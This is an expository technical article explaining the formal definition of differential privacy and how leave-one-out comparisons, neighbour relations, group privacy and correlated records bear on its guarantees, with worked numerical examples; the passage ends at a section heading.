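# Leave-one-out comparisons and the definition of differential privacy

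## What differential privacy requires and what a leave-one-out comparison measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that turn confidential data into published results. It limits how much the result can depend on any one person's record. The US Census Bureau adopted a form of it for the 2020 census, and *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2025) counts more than 200 formulations. A leave-one-out comparison is simpler. An analyst runs a procedure on a dataset, runs it again with one record missing, and measures how much the result changes.

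Differential privacy and leave-one-out comparisons look alike because both compare an outcome with a record to an outcome without it. A small leave-one-out difference is sometimes proof of privacy, but determining when requires the formal definition.

### Records, datasets, mechanisms and neighbours

A record is the data that one protected unit, usually a person, contributes. In machine learning, a record may be a single training example or all the data one user has supplied, and *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) treats that choice as central to what any guarantee means. A dataset is a multiset of records, so their order does not matter and duplicates count.

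A mechanism is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a number, a table, a synthetic dataset or all the weights of a neural network. Because the procedure is random, two runs on the same data can give different outputs. Mathematically, a mechanism M assigns to each dataset D a probability distribution M(D) over possible outputs. Differential privacy is a property that a mechanism can have. *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations* (Bailie, 2026) corrects the common misconception that it is a particular type of mechanism. To tell whether a published table or a trained model is differentially private, one therefore has to know the procedure that produced it.

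Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Authors disagree on whether this means that one dataset has an extra record or that both are the same size and one record has been swapped. Here, unless stated otherwise, it means that one record has been added or removed.

### The inequality and its quantifiers

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

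Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon bounds the ratio of the two probabilities. When epsilon and delta are both 0, the two distributions are identical and the output carries no information about the data. For small epsilon, e^ε is close to 1 + ε. Delta is a small additive allowance for exceeding that bound. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the version with delta = 0, often called pure differential privacy, under the name "ε-indistinguishability". *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added delta.

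Differential privacy must hold for every possible pair of neighbouring datasets, including datasets that nobody has ever collected. The definition assumes no probability distribution over the data, so all the randomness comes from the mechanism. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, point out that a deterministic mechanism therefore cannot be differentially private unless it ignores its input. If two datasets give different outputs, one can be turned into the other by adding and removing one record at a time. The output must change at some step, and an observer can tell the neighbouring datasets before and after that step apart with certainty.

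The requirement to check every set of outputs matters most when delta is positive. When delta is 0, comparing the probabilities of single outputs is enough, because the probability of a set is the sum of its members' probabilities. When delta is positive, comparing single outputs is not enough, as Dwork and colleagues warned when they introduced the term. For example, suppose a mechanism publishes a person's record next to a random 40-digit number. Each single output has a probability of at most 10^−40, far below any delta in use, so the mechanism would pass a check of single outputs. But the set of all outputs that contain the record has probability 1 when the record is in the data and 0 when it is not.

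The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. When delta = 0, this gives a lower bound as well as an upper one, so the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^−ε and e^ε (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014, *Differential Privacy*). In that case, an output that is impossible without a person's record must also be impossible with it.

### A count of 40 or 39

Suppose 40 people in a hospital's database have some diagnosis, and removing one patient's record lowers the count to 39. If the hospital publishes the exact count, it always releases 40 with the record and 39 without it. Let S contain only the output 40. The probability of S is 1 with the record and 0 without it, so no finite epsilon satisfies the definition. Anyone who already knows that exactly 39 of the other patients have the diagnosis learns that this patient has it too.

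Now let the hospital add noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 2 before it publishes. This is a symmetric, sharply peaked distribution whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c, the density of the released value t is ¼ · exp(−|t − c|/2). The ratio between the two cases is

exp((|t − 39| − |t − 40|)/2).

The distances from t to 39 and to 40 differ by at most 1, so the ratio stays between e^−0.5, about 0.61, and e^0.5, about 1.65. It is 0.61 for every release of 39 or less and 1.65 for every release of 40 or more, and it rises from one to the other between 39 and 40, passing 1 at 39.5. The same bounds hold for sets of outputs. For example, a release of 40 or more has probability 50% with the patient's record and about 30% without it, a ratio of 1.65.

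This argument does not depend on the count being 40. One record changes any count by at most one, so the same noise gives epsilon = 0.5 for every neighbouring pair, and the result is a property of the mechanism, not just of one patient in one hospital. In general, Dwork and colleagues set the Laplace scale to the sensitivity of the quantity divided by epsilon, where the (global) sensitivity is the most that one record can change the quantity in any dataset. The size of the database does not enter this formula, so the noise here has a standard deviation of about 2.8 whether the count is 40 or 40 million.

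The shape of the noise matters as well as its size. One of Bailie's example mechanisms adds a random whole number between −10 and 10, each equally likely. Applied to the two counts, it can produce 30 to 50 with the record and 29 to 49 without it. An output of 50 therefore proves that the record is present, and when the record is present, this output occurs in an average of one in 21 runs. Although this noise spreads more widely than the Laplace noise above, it satisfies the definition only with a delta of at least 1/21.

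### Privacy loss, Gaussian noise and delta

The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's likelihood under D to its likelihood under D′. It is random because the output is drawn by running the mechanism on D. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) presents it as the log-likelihood ratio of a statistical test, with a separate random variable for each pair of neighbours. Pure differential privacy requires the privacy loss to stay within ±ε for every pair. In the Laplace example, it is exactly 0.5 half of the time, exactly −0.5 about 30% of the time, and in between otherwise.

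With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2, the privacy loss at a released value t is (t − 39.5)/4, which grows without limit as t grows. A release of 43.5 gives a loss of 1, and a release of 47.5 gives a loss of 2. Large values of t are rare but possible, so Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any epsilon, as Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy*.

The noisy count satisfies a whole curve of (epsilon, delta) pairs, so a report that quotes only one pair is correct but incomplete. For a given epsilon, the smallest permissible delta is the largest value of P(A) − e^ε·Q(A) over all sets A of outputs, where P and Q are the two output distributions. *Diffusion Sensitivity Geometry and Strong Duality for Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2026) uses this expression to obtain the exact curve for Gaussian noise. For the count with standard deviation 2, delta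 is about 0.05 at epsilon = 0.5, about 0.007 at epsilon = 1 and about 0.00001 at epsilon = 2.

Delta measures only the part of the probability that exceeds e^ε·Q, so it can be smaller than the probability that the privacy loss exceeds epsilon. For the count, the privacy loss exceeds 1 in about 4% of runs, while the delta at epsilon = 1 is only 0.7%. People often read (ε, δ) as "pure epsilon, except with probability delta", which *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) lists as a mistake.

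A harder objection is that delta can hide severe privacy failures. Bailie describes two mechanisms that meet the definition. One publishes a randomly chosen fraction delta of the records in full, and the other publishes the entire dataset with probability delta and otherwise behaves well. Bailie concludes that the relaxed definition is "nonsensical". Mironov concludes more narrowly that a single (epsilon, delta) pair doesn't show whether privacy beyond epsilon degrades gradually or collapses completely. The standard advice is to keep delta far below one divided by the number of people in the data. This makes the first mechanism unlikely to publish anyone's record, but the second would still publish the entire dataset when it failed. The objection therefore has force when only a single pair is given, but much less when the mechanism's full curve of epsilon and delta values is known. That curve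 is known for Gaussian noise, which Ponomareva and colleagues note does not fail catastrophically.

Gaussian noise is worth the complication partly because its tails fall off faster than Laplace tails of the same standard deviation. When the output is a long vector, Gaussian noise also depends on the straight-line (ℓ2) distance that one record can move the output. This distance is never larger, and often much smaller, than the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate, which determines the Laplace noise.

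### Rényi divergence

A family of distances between distributions, the Rényi divergences, compresses the privacy loss into one number per order α. For α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α equals 1/(α − 1) · ln E[exp((α − 1)L)], where L is the privacy loss when the output comes from P. Large losses get more weight as α rises. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the mean privacy loss, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the largest possible loss, and a bound on that loss for all neighbouring pairs is pure differential privacy.

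For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on a quantity with sensitivity 1, the divergence of order α is α/(2σ²), as given in *DPSUR* (2023). The noisy count with σ = 2 therefore has a divergence of 0.125 at order 1, 0.25 at order 2 and 1.25 at order 10, and the divergence grows without bound as the order increases. With Laplace noise of scale 2, the divergence starts at about 0.11 and levels off at 0.5. The two mechanisms have similar divergences at order 1 and differ only in their rare large losses.

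Mironov used the divergence to define Rényi differential privacy. A mechanism satisfies it at order α and level ρ if D_α(M(D)‖M(D′)) ≤ ρ for every neighbouring pair, so, like the original definition, it covers all datasets. Such a mechanism is also (ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-differentially private for any δ between 0 and 1. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this conversion. The conversion can overstate ε; for the noisy count at δ = 0.00001, it gives about 2.5 even with the best choice of α, while the exact curve gives 2.

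### What an observer can guess

The definition has an equivalent reading as a limit on guessing. An observer sees the output and must decide whether the patient's record was in the data. Let S be the set of outputs on which the observer answers "yes". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true positive rate, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate, and the defining inequality becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

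Swapping the two datasets gives the matching limit on correct "no" answers. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if these limits hold for every neighbouring pair and every decision rule. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can detect a present record at most 13.6% of the time.

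By Bayes' rule, the same bound means that seeing an output multiplies an observer's odds that the record is present by at most e^ε. If the odds start even and epsilon is 1, the observer's probability rises to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) quote this ceiling for the worst-case observer in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*. An observer who starts at 1% ends at no more than 2.7%. For the Laplace count with epsilon = 0.5 and even starting odds, the ceiling is 62.2%. The best possible rule, answering "yes" whenever the release is above 39.5, is right 61.1% of the time, slightly below the ceiling because releases between 39 and 40 provide weaker evidence.

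Two properties make the definition practical to work with. Post-processing, meaning any computation on the output alone, cannot raise epsilon or delta. Under composition, when several mechanisms run on the same data, their epsilons and deltas at worst add up, so two independent noisy counts at scale 2 together have epsilon = 1.

### The leave-one-out comparison as one pair

For a fixed dataset D and a fixed record z in it, a leave-one-out comparison is between M(D) and M(D∖z), where D∖z is D without z. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this for trained models as the statistical distance between two distributions of a model's predictions, one from training with the record and one from training without it. Each distribution is taken over the randomness of training.

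D and D∖z are neighbours because they differ by one removed record, so comparing them is one of the cases the definition covers. The comparison corresponds to an observer who knows the whole dataset except whether it contains z. If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the inequality holds for every leave-one-out pair, in both directions, with the same ε and δ.

Small leave-one-out differences on one dataset do not imply differential privacy. Suppose the hospital publishes only whether its count exceeds 100, with no noise. With 40 patients, the answer is "no" whichever record is removed, so every leave-one-out comparison gives a difference of zero under any distance measure. With 101 patients, removing one flips the answer with certainty, so the mechanism has no finite epsilon. Ye and colleagues likewise distinguish their quantity, which measures the loss for specific datasets, from differential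 privacy, which takes the maximum over all possible datasets. They consider the dataset-specific measure useful because a worst-case bound is the same for every record and cannot show which people in a given training set are the most exposed.

### The choices that decide how far a comparison reaches

Bailie and colleagues argue that the answers to five questions specify any version of differential privacy: who is eligible for protection, where the protection extends, what its unit is, how change in the output is measured, and how much change is allowed. A leave-one-out result depends on similar choices, though researchers often leave some of them unstated.

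The neighbour rule affects how a leave-one-out result relates to the guarantee. Swanberg and colleagues use a definition in which neighbours have equal size, so D and D∖z are not neighbours, and a result about removal needs an extra step before it bears on the guarantee. The unit behind the rule matters just as much. Bailie and colleagues give the example of a platform that protects single messages. Its epsilon can look very small while a person who sends many messages a day remains at great risk.

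Differential privacy requires its bound to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. An analyst who leaves one record out of one dataset, or each of its n records in turn, checks only some of these pairs. An epsilon that holds for one fixed dataset and one fixed record is a per-instance privacy loss.

Differential privacy compares two output distributions whose randomness comes from the mechanism, with the data treated as fixed. An ordinary regression has no such randomness, so the shift in a coefficient after a deletion is only a distance between two numbers, and no privacy loss can be derived from it. In the work of Ye and colleagues, the randomness comes from the training algorithm. In Bayesian statistics, it can come from the posterior, the distribution of parameters given the data, if someone releases a random draw from it. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) analyses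 this case with Rényi divergences between the posteriors on n and n − 1 records, treating the two directions separately because the divergence is not symmetric.

Predictions are computed from a model's weights, so by post-processing they can reveal no more than the weights do, and often they reveal less. If the mechanism releases the weights, a small difference in predictions on a few queries doesn't show how much someone could learn from the weights.

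The last choice is how to measure the distance between the two distributions. Ye and colleagues show that the difference in average predictions recovers familiar measures of a record's influence and of memorisation, but two distributions can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, covers the whole distribution, but a small value does not guarantee privacy. Dwork and colleagues describe a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's row. Every output exposes someone, but changing one row moves the output distribution by only 1/n in total variation, or 0.001 for a database of 1,000 people. KL divergence, which Ye and colleagues mainly use, averages the privacy loss, and Mironov notes that it can be finite even where the Rényi divergence of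 every order above 1 is infinite.

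## Removing a record, adding one and replacing one

Two datasets can differ by one record in several ways, and the meaning of a given epsilon depends on which one the definition uses. Under the add/remove relation, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one relation, the datasets are the same size but differ in one record. Under the zero-out relation, one dataset has a blank record where the other has a real one.

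*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the current official guidance in the United States from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses other names for the first two relations. *Unbounded differential privacy* compares datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one person's data, while *bounded differential privacy* compares datasets of the same size in which one person's data has changed.

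Leave-one-out analysis matches the add/remove relation. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) defines two datasets as neighbours under this relation if deleting a record from one gives the other.

### A sum of values between −1 and 1

Suppose each record holds a number between −1 and 1, and a mechanism releases the sum plus Laplace noise of scale 2. Removing a record changes the sum by at most 1, so epsilon is 0.5 under the add/remove relation. Replacing a −1 with a 1 changes the sum by 2, so the same mechanism has an epsilon of 1 under the replace-one relation. Ponomareva and colleagues use such a sum to explain why a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong as an add/remove guarantee with the same epsilon.

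Zeroing out a record also changes the sum by at most 1, since a blank record contributes 0. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), researchers introduced this relation to bridge the other two and to simplify proofs. It cancels a record's influence while keeping the dataset's size fixed. This has the same effect as deletion on a sum but not on an average, because a blank record still counts in the denominator.

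The factor of two depends on what the mechanism releases. In the hospital's count, each record contributes 0 or 1, so replacing or removing a patient changes the count by at most 1. For the average of 100 values between −1 and 1, replacing or removing a record can change the result by up to 0.02. Replacement can change the output more than removal when two records can change it in opposite directions, as −1 and 1 do in the sum.

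### Converting one guarantee into the other

To replace z with z′, one can first remove z and then add z′. If D′ is the dataset after the swap, an (ε, δ) guarantee under the add/remove relation applies to each step:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D∖z) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ) + δ.

Multiplying this out gives a replace-one guarantee with an epsilon of 2ε and a delta of (1 + e^ε)δ. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) states this conversion. For example, an add/remove guarantee with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.00001 becomes a replace-one guarantee with epsilon = 2 and delta of about 0.000037.

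The conversion holds for every mechanism, so it can be loose for a particular one. If Gaussian noise gives the hospital's count an add/remove guarantee of (1, 0.00001), the count has the same guarantee under replace-one, so the conversion doubles epsilon unnecessarily. The conversion is nearly tight for the sum of values between −1 and 1, where the exact delta at epsilon = 2 is about 0.000032. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) recommends computing the replace-one curve directly where the algorithm allows it.

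Doubling epsilon without raising delta can understate the risk. Suppose Gaussian noise gives the sum an add/remove epsilon of 4.4 at delta = 0.00001. The exact replace-one epsilon at the same delta is about 10, more than twice as large. The general conversion, with a final delta of 0.00001, gives about 11. Pradhan and colleagues find that epsilon can also more than double in DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's influence on a step and adds noise. The effect is largest when the noise is low and each step uses a large share of the data.

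There is no general way to convert a replace-one guarantee into an add/remove guarantee. A mechanism that publishes the exact number of records has epsilon = 0 and delta = 0 under replace-one, because neighbouring datasets are always the same size. Under add/remove, neighbouring datasets differ in size by one record, so the published count reveals with certainty which of the two the mechanism ran on. A replace-one guarantee therefore may not limit a leave-one-out difference at all.

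Replacement can also enter an add/remove analysis through the way a training method samples its data. With Poisson sampling, each record enters a batch independently, so an extra record joins some batches without displacing others. With batches of fixed size, an extra record pushes another one out. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that the noise must then be twice as large for the same guarantee. If the noise is not increased, epsilon can rise by far more than a factor of two. In one setting with 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 0.1% and delta = 0.000001, the paper reports an epsilon of 0.96 for Poisson sampling and 15.26 for fixed-size batches with the same noise.

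### Checking both directions

Differential privacy bounds the divergence between the output distributions of a leave-one-out pair in both directions. A study that reports a single KL or Rényi divergence for each record covers only one direction, and the divergence in the other can be much larger. Suppose a mechanism prints a warning in 1% of runs when a record z is in the data and never prints it otherwise. When the mechanism runs on the dataset without z, the privacy loss is always about 0.01. When it runs on the dataset with z, the loss is infinite in 1% of runs, because the warning proves that z is present.

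An analysis has to check both orders, even after finding that one is worse. Lebeda and colleagues show this with a mechanism that samples each record with probability 1/2 and releases a single bit. If the sample contains a 1, the bit is 1 with probability 3/4; otherwise, it is 0 with probability 3/4. On a dataset of zeros, the mechanism therefore releases 0 in 75% of runs. Adding one record that holds a 1 lowers this to 50%.

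After a single run, putting the dataset with the extra record first gives a delta at least as large as the reverse order at every epsilon. After two runs, the worse order depends on epsilon:

| Epsilon | Delta, dataset with the extra record first | Delta, dataset without it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

Google's differential privacy library avoids the problem by computing both orders and taking the larger delta. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that computing both is unnecessary for Gaussian noise with Poisson sampling. They searched a wide range of settings for that case and found no counterexample.

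An analyst who leaves out each record of D in turn and compares the outputs in both orders has not tested what happens when D gains a record. Suppose a hospital with 40 diagnosed patients publishes whether it has more than 40. Removing any patient leaves the answer at "no", but adding a diagnosed patient changes it to "yes".

### When the number of records is public

Replace-one is a natural choice when the size of the dataset can be public. NIST notes that this definition, also called bounded, lets a mechanism release the total size with no noise. A public size also makes it easier to set the noise for other quantities. If a dataset always has 100 records with values between −1 and 1, an analyst can scale the noise on the average to a maximum change of 0.02. Under add/remove, the size is confidential, and the noise has to cover much smaller datasets too. In a dataset with two records, a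 1 and a −1, deleting one moves the average by 1.

The Census Bureau, for example, used the replace-one relation in its privacy analysis of the 2020 US Census. It published each state's population exactly, because these totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The replace-one relation alone allows only the national total to be exact, because replacing a resident of Ohio with a resident of Texas changes both states' totals. Publishing the state totals exactly requires a further restriction on which replacements count.

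### The label of a known member

A patient's neighbours may already know that she is in a hospital's database, and the sensitive fact is her test result. The relevant comparison then replaces her record, so that her result is positive in one version of the database and negative in the other.

Comparing a positive result with a negative one involves two steps, removing her actual record and then adding one with the other result. A leave-one-out study of the real data measures only the effect of the first step. Measuring the second requires running the procedure on data that include a made-up record.

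Under an add/remove guarantee with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, an observer who starts with even odds can become at most 73% confident that a woman's record is present, but up to 88% confident about her result. One example is a sum that counts each positive result as 1 and each negative result as −1, with Laplace noise of scale 1 added. An observer who knows all the other records and that her result would be positive can guess whether she is in the data with 70% accuracy. An observer who knows the other records and that she is in the data can guess her result with 82% accuracy.

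Some definitions protect only part of a record. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* lists versions in which neighbouring datasets differ in one attribute of one record, or in one bit of an attribute. In label differential privacy, neighbouring datasets differ only in one record's label, such as the diagnosis attached to a scan. The published version of *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case of the replace-one relation.

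### Measuring the gap in trained models

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether attackers can exploit the gap between the two relations. They trained many models with differential privacy, half on data with a target record z and half on data with a substitute z′ in its place. They then guessed which record each model had trained on. The error rates of these guesses give a lower bound on epsilon. If this bound exceeds the add/remove epsilon, that epsilon overstates the protection against a replacement attack.

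Their most extreme pair of datasets is analogous to the sum of values between −1 and 1. A record's gradient is its contribution to a training step, and DP-SGD caps its length at C. In the constructed data, z always contributes a gradient of length C, z′ contributes one of the same length in the opposite direction, and all other records contribute nothing. Removing z therefore shifts a step by C, while replacing it with z′ shifts the step by 2C.

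The team used 25,000 training runs for each estimate and set delta to 0.00001. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove bound and closely tracked the replace-one bound. They repeated the test with steps that sampled 100%, 25% and 6.25% of the data. When each step uses all the data, by their formula, noise that gives a replace-one epsilon of 10 gives an add/remove epsilon of about 4.4. The leakage measured by an attack can therefore far exceed the add/remove bound while staying within the replace-one bound.

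They also tested models trained on real datasets, using 2,500 models for each estimate. In the strongest attack, they found the parameter that moved least during training and gave z and z′ opposite gradients on that parameter alone. The other attacks changed only the training data. For these, they chose a target on which a model trained without privacy had low confidence, and replaced it with one of three substitutes:

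- an artificial input with the same label, optimised so that its gradient opposed the target's
- the same input with a wrong label
- a real record from outside the training set whose gradient opposed the target's most strongly

| Model and training data | Trainable parameters | Attack with altered gradients | Attacks with altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer of an image model (ViT-B-16), 500 CIFAR10 images | 768 | Exceeded the add/remove bound | Exceeded it at high sampling rates |
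| Last layer of a text model (Sentence-BERT), 5,000 sentences from SST-2 | 384 | Exceeded the add/remove bound | Exceeded it, but fell short of the replace-one bound |
| Small network trained from scratch, 50,000 Purchase100 records | 89,828 | Exceeded the add/remove bound | Did not exceed it |

The attack with altered gradients requires interfering with training, which Pradhan and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The attacks with altered records are more realistic but weaker. On the image model, they became less effective later in training and when each step sampled less of the data. Their failure on the network trained from scratch does not prove that network safe, because an attack gives only a lower bound on leakage. On the image model at the lowest sampling rate, the estimates were still rising after 2,500 runs.

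These results are consistent with the add/remove guarantee, which allows a larger epsilon for replacements. They show that the larger epsilon reflects real leakage, not just cautious accounting. Most differential privacy libraries, including Opacus, compute epsilon under add/remove, so someone who trains a model on sensitive labels and quotes the library's figure will overstate how well the labels are protected.

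### What counts as one record

The unit of privacy is the data that counts as one record. It may be a single event, and NIST's *event‐level privacy* gives a transaction or a row as examples. *The Local Model*, from the open-source privacy software project OpenDP, distinguishes event-level guarantees from user-level and person-level ones. A user-level guarantee covers all the data of one account, so a traveller who opens a new account for every trip is protected for only one trip at a time. A person-level guarantee covers all the trips together.

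For text, a record might be a short passage, a document or everything one author wrote, and Ponomareva and colleagues note that choosing the right unit is hard. The choice of unit is separate from the choice between removal and replacement. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines user-level versions of both relations, in which all records with the same user identifier change together. A leave-one-out study of users likewise must delete all of a user's records at once.

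A guarantee for single records extends to groups of records, but it weakens quickly. Repeating the argument for replacement over k additions or removals gives an epsilon of kε and a delta of

(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ.

This property is called group privacy, and the conversion to replace-one is the case k = 2. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user contributes at most 20 training examples and the guarantee for one example has epsilon = 2 and delta = 10^−24. Using a slightly looser formula, they obtain a user-level epsilon of 40 and a delta of 0.0000047. The formula above lowers delta to about 0.00000004 but leaves epsilon at 40. An epsilon that large allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of more than 10^17.

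With a more typical starting delta of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 1 for one record, the bound on delta fails much sooner. It exceeds 1 once a user has 13 records, so it no longer limits anything. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest using mechanisms that protect users directly or lowering the cap on examples per user.

Group privacy does not carry over to leave-one-out results on a single dataset. The argument for group privacy removes records one at a time and needs a bound on the change at each step. Differential privacy gives a bound for every step, but leave-one-out results measure only the first, from the full dataset to one with a single record missing. Suppose a clinic publishes whether any of its records shows a rare disease, and the only two that do belong to the same patient. Deleting any one record leaves the answer at "yes", so every leave-one-out difference is zero, but deleting both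 of that patient's records changes the answer to "no".

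## What the comparison says about a person when records are related

A leave-one-out comparison considers a procedure's output with and without one particular record in the input. Everything else is the same in both cases, including the other records and the people themselves, with their relatives and habits. The comparison therefore measures what using that record adds to the output, which can be much less than what the output reveals about the person.

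### A smoker and a study of smoking

Cynthia Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, has illustrated the difference with research on smoking. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, imagine a health insurer that knows of no link between smoking and lung disease until a clinical study reports one. The insurer then charges every smoker more, including those who took no part in the study.

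*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* applies the same reasoning to the first Cancer Prevention Study, a large American study that ended in 1972. Its findings can raise the insurance premiums of a chain smoker born later, but the study cannot have breached the smoker's confidentiality because it never held their data. By the paper's standard, an unwanted inference is a breach only if using the person's record caused it.

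Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from using a person's record. The insurer's decision is computed from the study's output, so the same bound applies to it by the post-processing property. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the insurer would raise a smoker's premium with probability 30% if she stayed out of the study. If she takes part, the probability is at most about 49%. If the insurer would almost certainly raise her premium even without her record, differential privacy does nothing to prevent it.

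### The dispute over hidden assumptions

Two records are dependent if seeing one changes what an observer should expect of the other. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that dependence weakens the protection. They wanted a privacy definition to hide all evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces two people, who then become friends. Deleting Bob's account and his own friendships leaves the other two people's friendship in the data. They concluded that a person's record holds all the evidence about them only when records are independent. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a 2012 lecture on that work, Machanavajjhala presented dependence as a reason for privacy definitions specific to each domain.

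Dependence between records can greatly weaken a person's protection. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a number between 0 and 1, and a mechanism publishes the average with Laplace noise. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 0.001, so noise of scale 0.002 gives ε = 0.5 under the replace-one relation. If an observer knows that all 1,000 numbers are equal, the release typically reveals everyone's number to within a few thousandths. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) uses a case of this kind to show how weak the protection can be. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) finds that perfect dependence among n people can multiply the privacy loss by n. For twins whose records always match, the guarantee is only 2ε, because changing one twin's record means changing the other's too.

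Some researchers concluded that differential privacy depends on a hidden assumption. Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal wrote in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable* (2016) that its mechanisms assume independent records. Cuff and Yu found a different assumption, that the observer already knows every record but one. Neither assumption appears in the formal definition, which involves no distribution over the data.

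Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, objected in the comments on a blog post by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*. McSherry wrote that even when records are dependent, the guarantee still ensures that no disclosure results from taking part. In McSherry's terms, differential privacy conceals the data *from* each individual but not the data *about* each individual. Mittal replied that deleting one's own genetic data may not protect a secret if a close relative's data remain. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution.

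### Ada and Byron

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "changing a record". In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's. Each person's health status determines the record they submit, and the records and the added noise determine the output.

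Suppose the survey publishes the number of positive records with Laplace noise of scale 2, so ε = 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume Byron always has the same status as Ada.

In the associative reading, we condition on Ada's record, which means we look only at the cases in which it has a certain value. When her record is positive, so is Byron's, and the count is 2 higher than when both are negative. The probability of an output can therefore differ between these cases by a factor of e, or about 2.7, which corresponds to 2ε.

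In the causal reading, we intervene on Ada's record by setting its value in the survey's input and leaving the other records alone. Byron's record does not change, so the count moves by 1 and the probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Epidemiologists call this factor a relative risk.

Intervening on Ada's health status has a larger effect than intervening on her record, because her status affects the output both through her own record and through Byron's genes and his record. The combined effect can be 2ε. Intervening on Byron's status has an effect of at most ε, because a son's genes do not cause his mother's. Differential privacy limits the effect of what a person submits to the survey, but Ada's genes also affect what Byron submits.

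The mathematics shows where the two readings part. Let z be Ada's record and r all the other records together. For an output o,

intervening: Pr[o | do(z)] = Σ_r P(r) · Pr[M(r, z) = o]

conditioning: Pr[o | z] = Σ_r P(r | z) · Pr[M(r, z) = o].

Changing z alters each probability Pr[M(r, z) = o] by a factor of at most e^ε. Intervening on z leaves the weights P(r) the same, so the whole sum also changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Conditioning on z changes the weights as well, and differential privacy does not limit that change.

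If the records are independent, P(r | z) equals P(r) and the two sums are identical. If an observer already knows all the other records, only one value of r is possible, so the weights cannot change. The two supposed assumptions are therefore conditions under which the associative reading gives the same bound as the causal reading, which requires neither of them.

Tschantz and colleagues compare several such definitions with pure differential privacy. They use the replace-one relation and allow a blank record for someone who does not take part. A population here is a probability distribution over all the records.

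| How the record changes | Populations covered | Relation to differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on all records | All | Equivalent |
| Conditioning on one record | All | Stronger |
| Conditioning on one record | All with independent records | Equivalent |
| Intervening on all records | All, or any given one | Equivalent |
| Intervening on one record | All | Equivalent |
| Intervening on one record | One given population | Weaker |

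The weaker version fails on combinations of records that never occur in the given population. Suppose a dataset has two records that can be 0, 1 or 2, but nobody in the population has a 2. A mechanism outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that it always outputs 0 when both records are 2. Setting one record to 2 doesn't change the output probabilities, because the other is never 2. But the datasets (2, 2) and (2, 1) are neighbours, and an output of 1 has probability 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, so no finite epsilon can bound the ratio between them. Requiring the comparison to hold for all populations solves this problem, because for any values of the other records, there is a population that fixes them at those values.

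### Beliefs with and without the record

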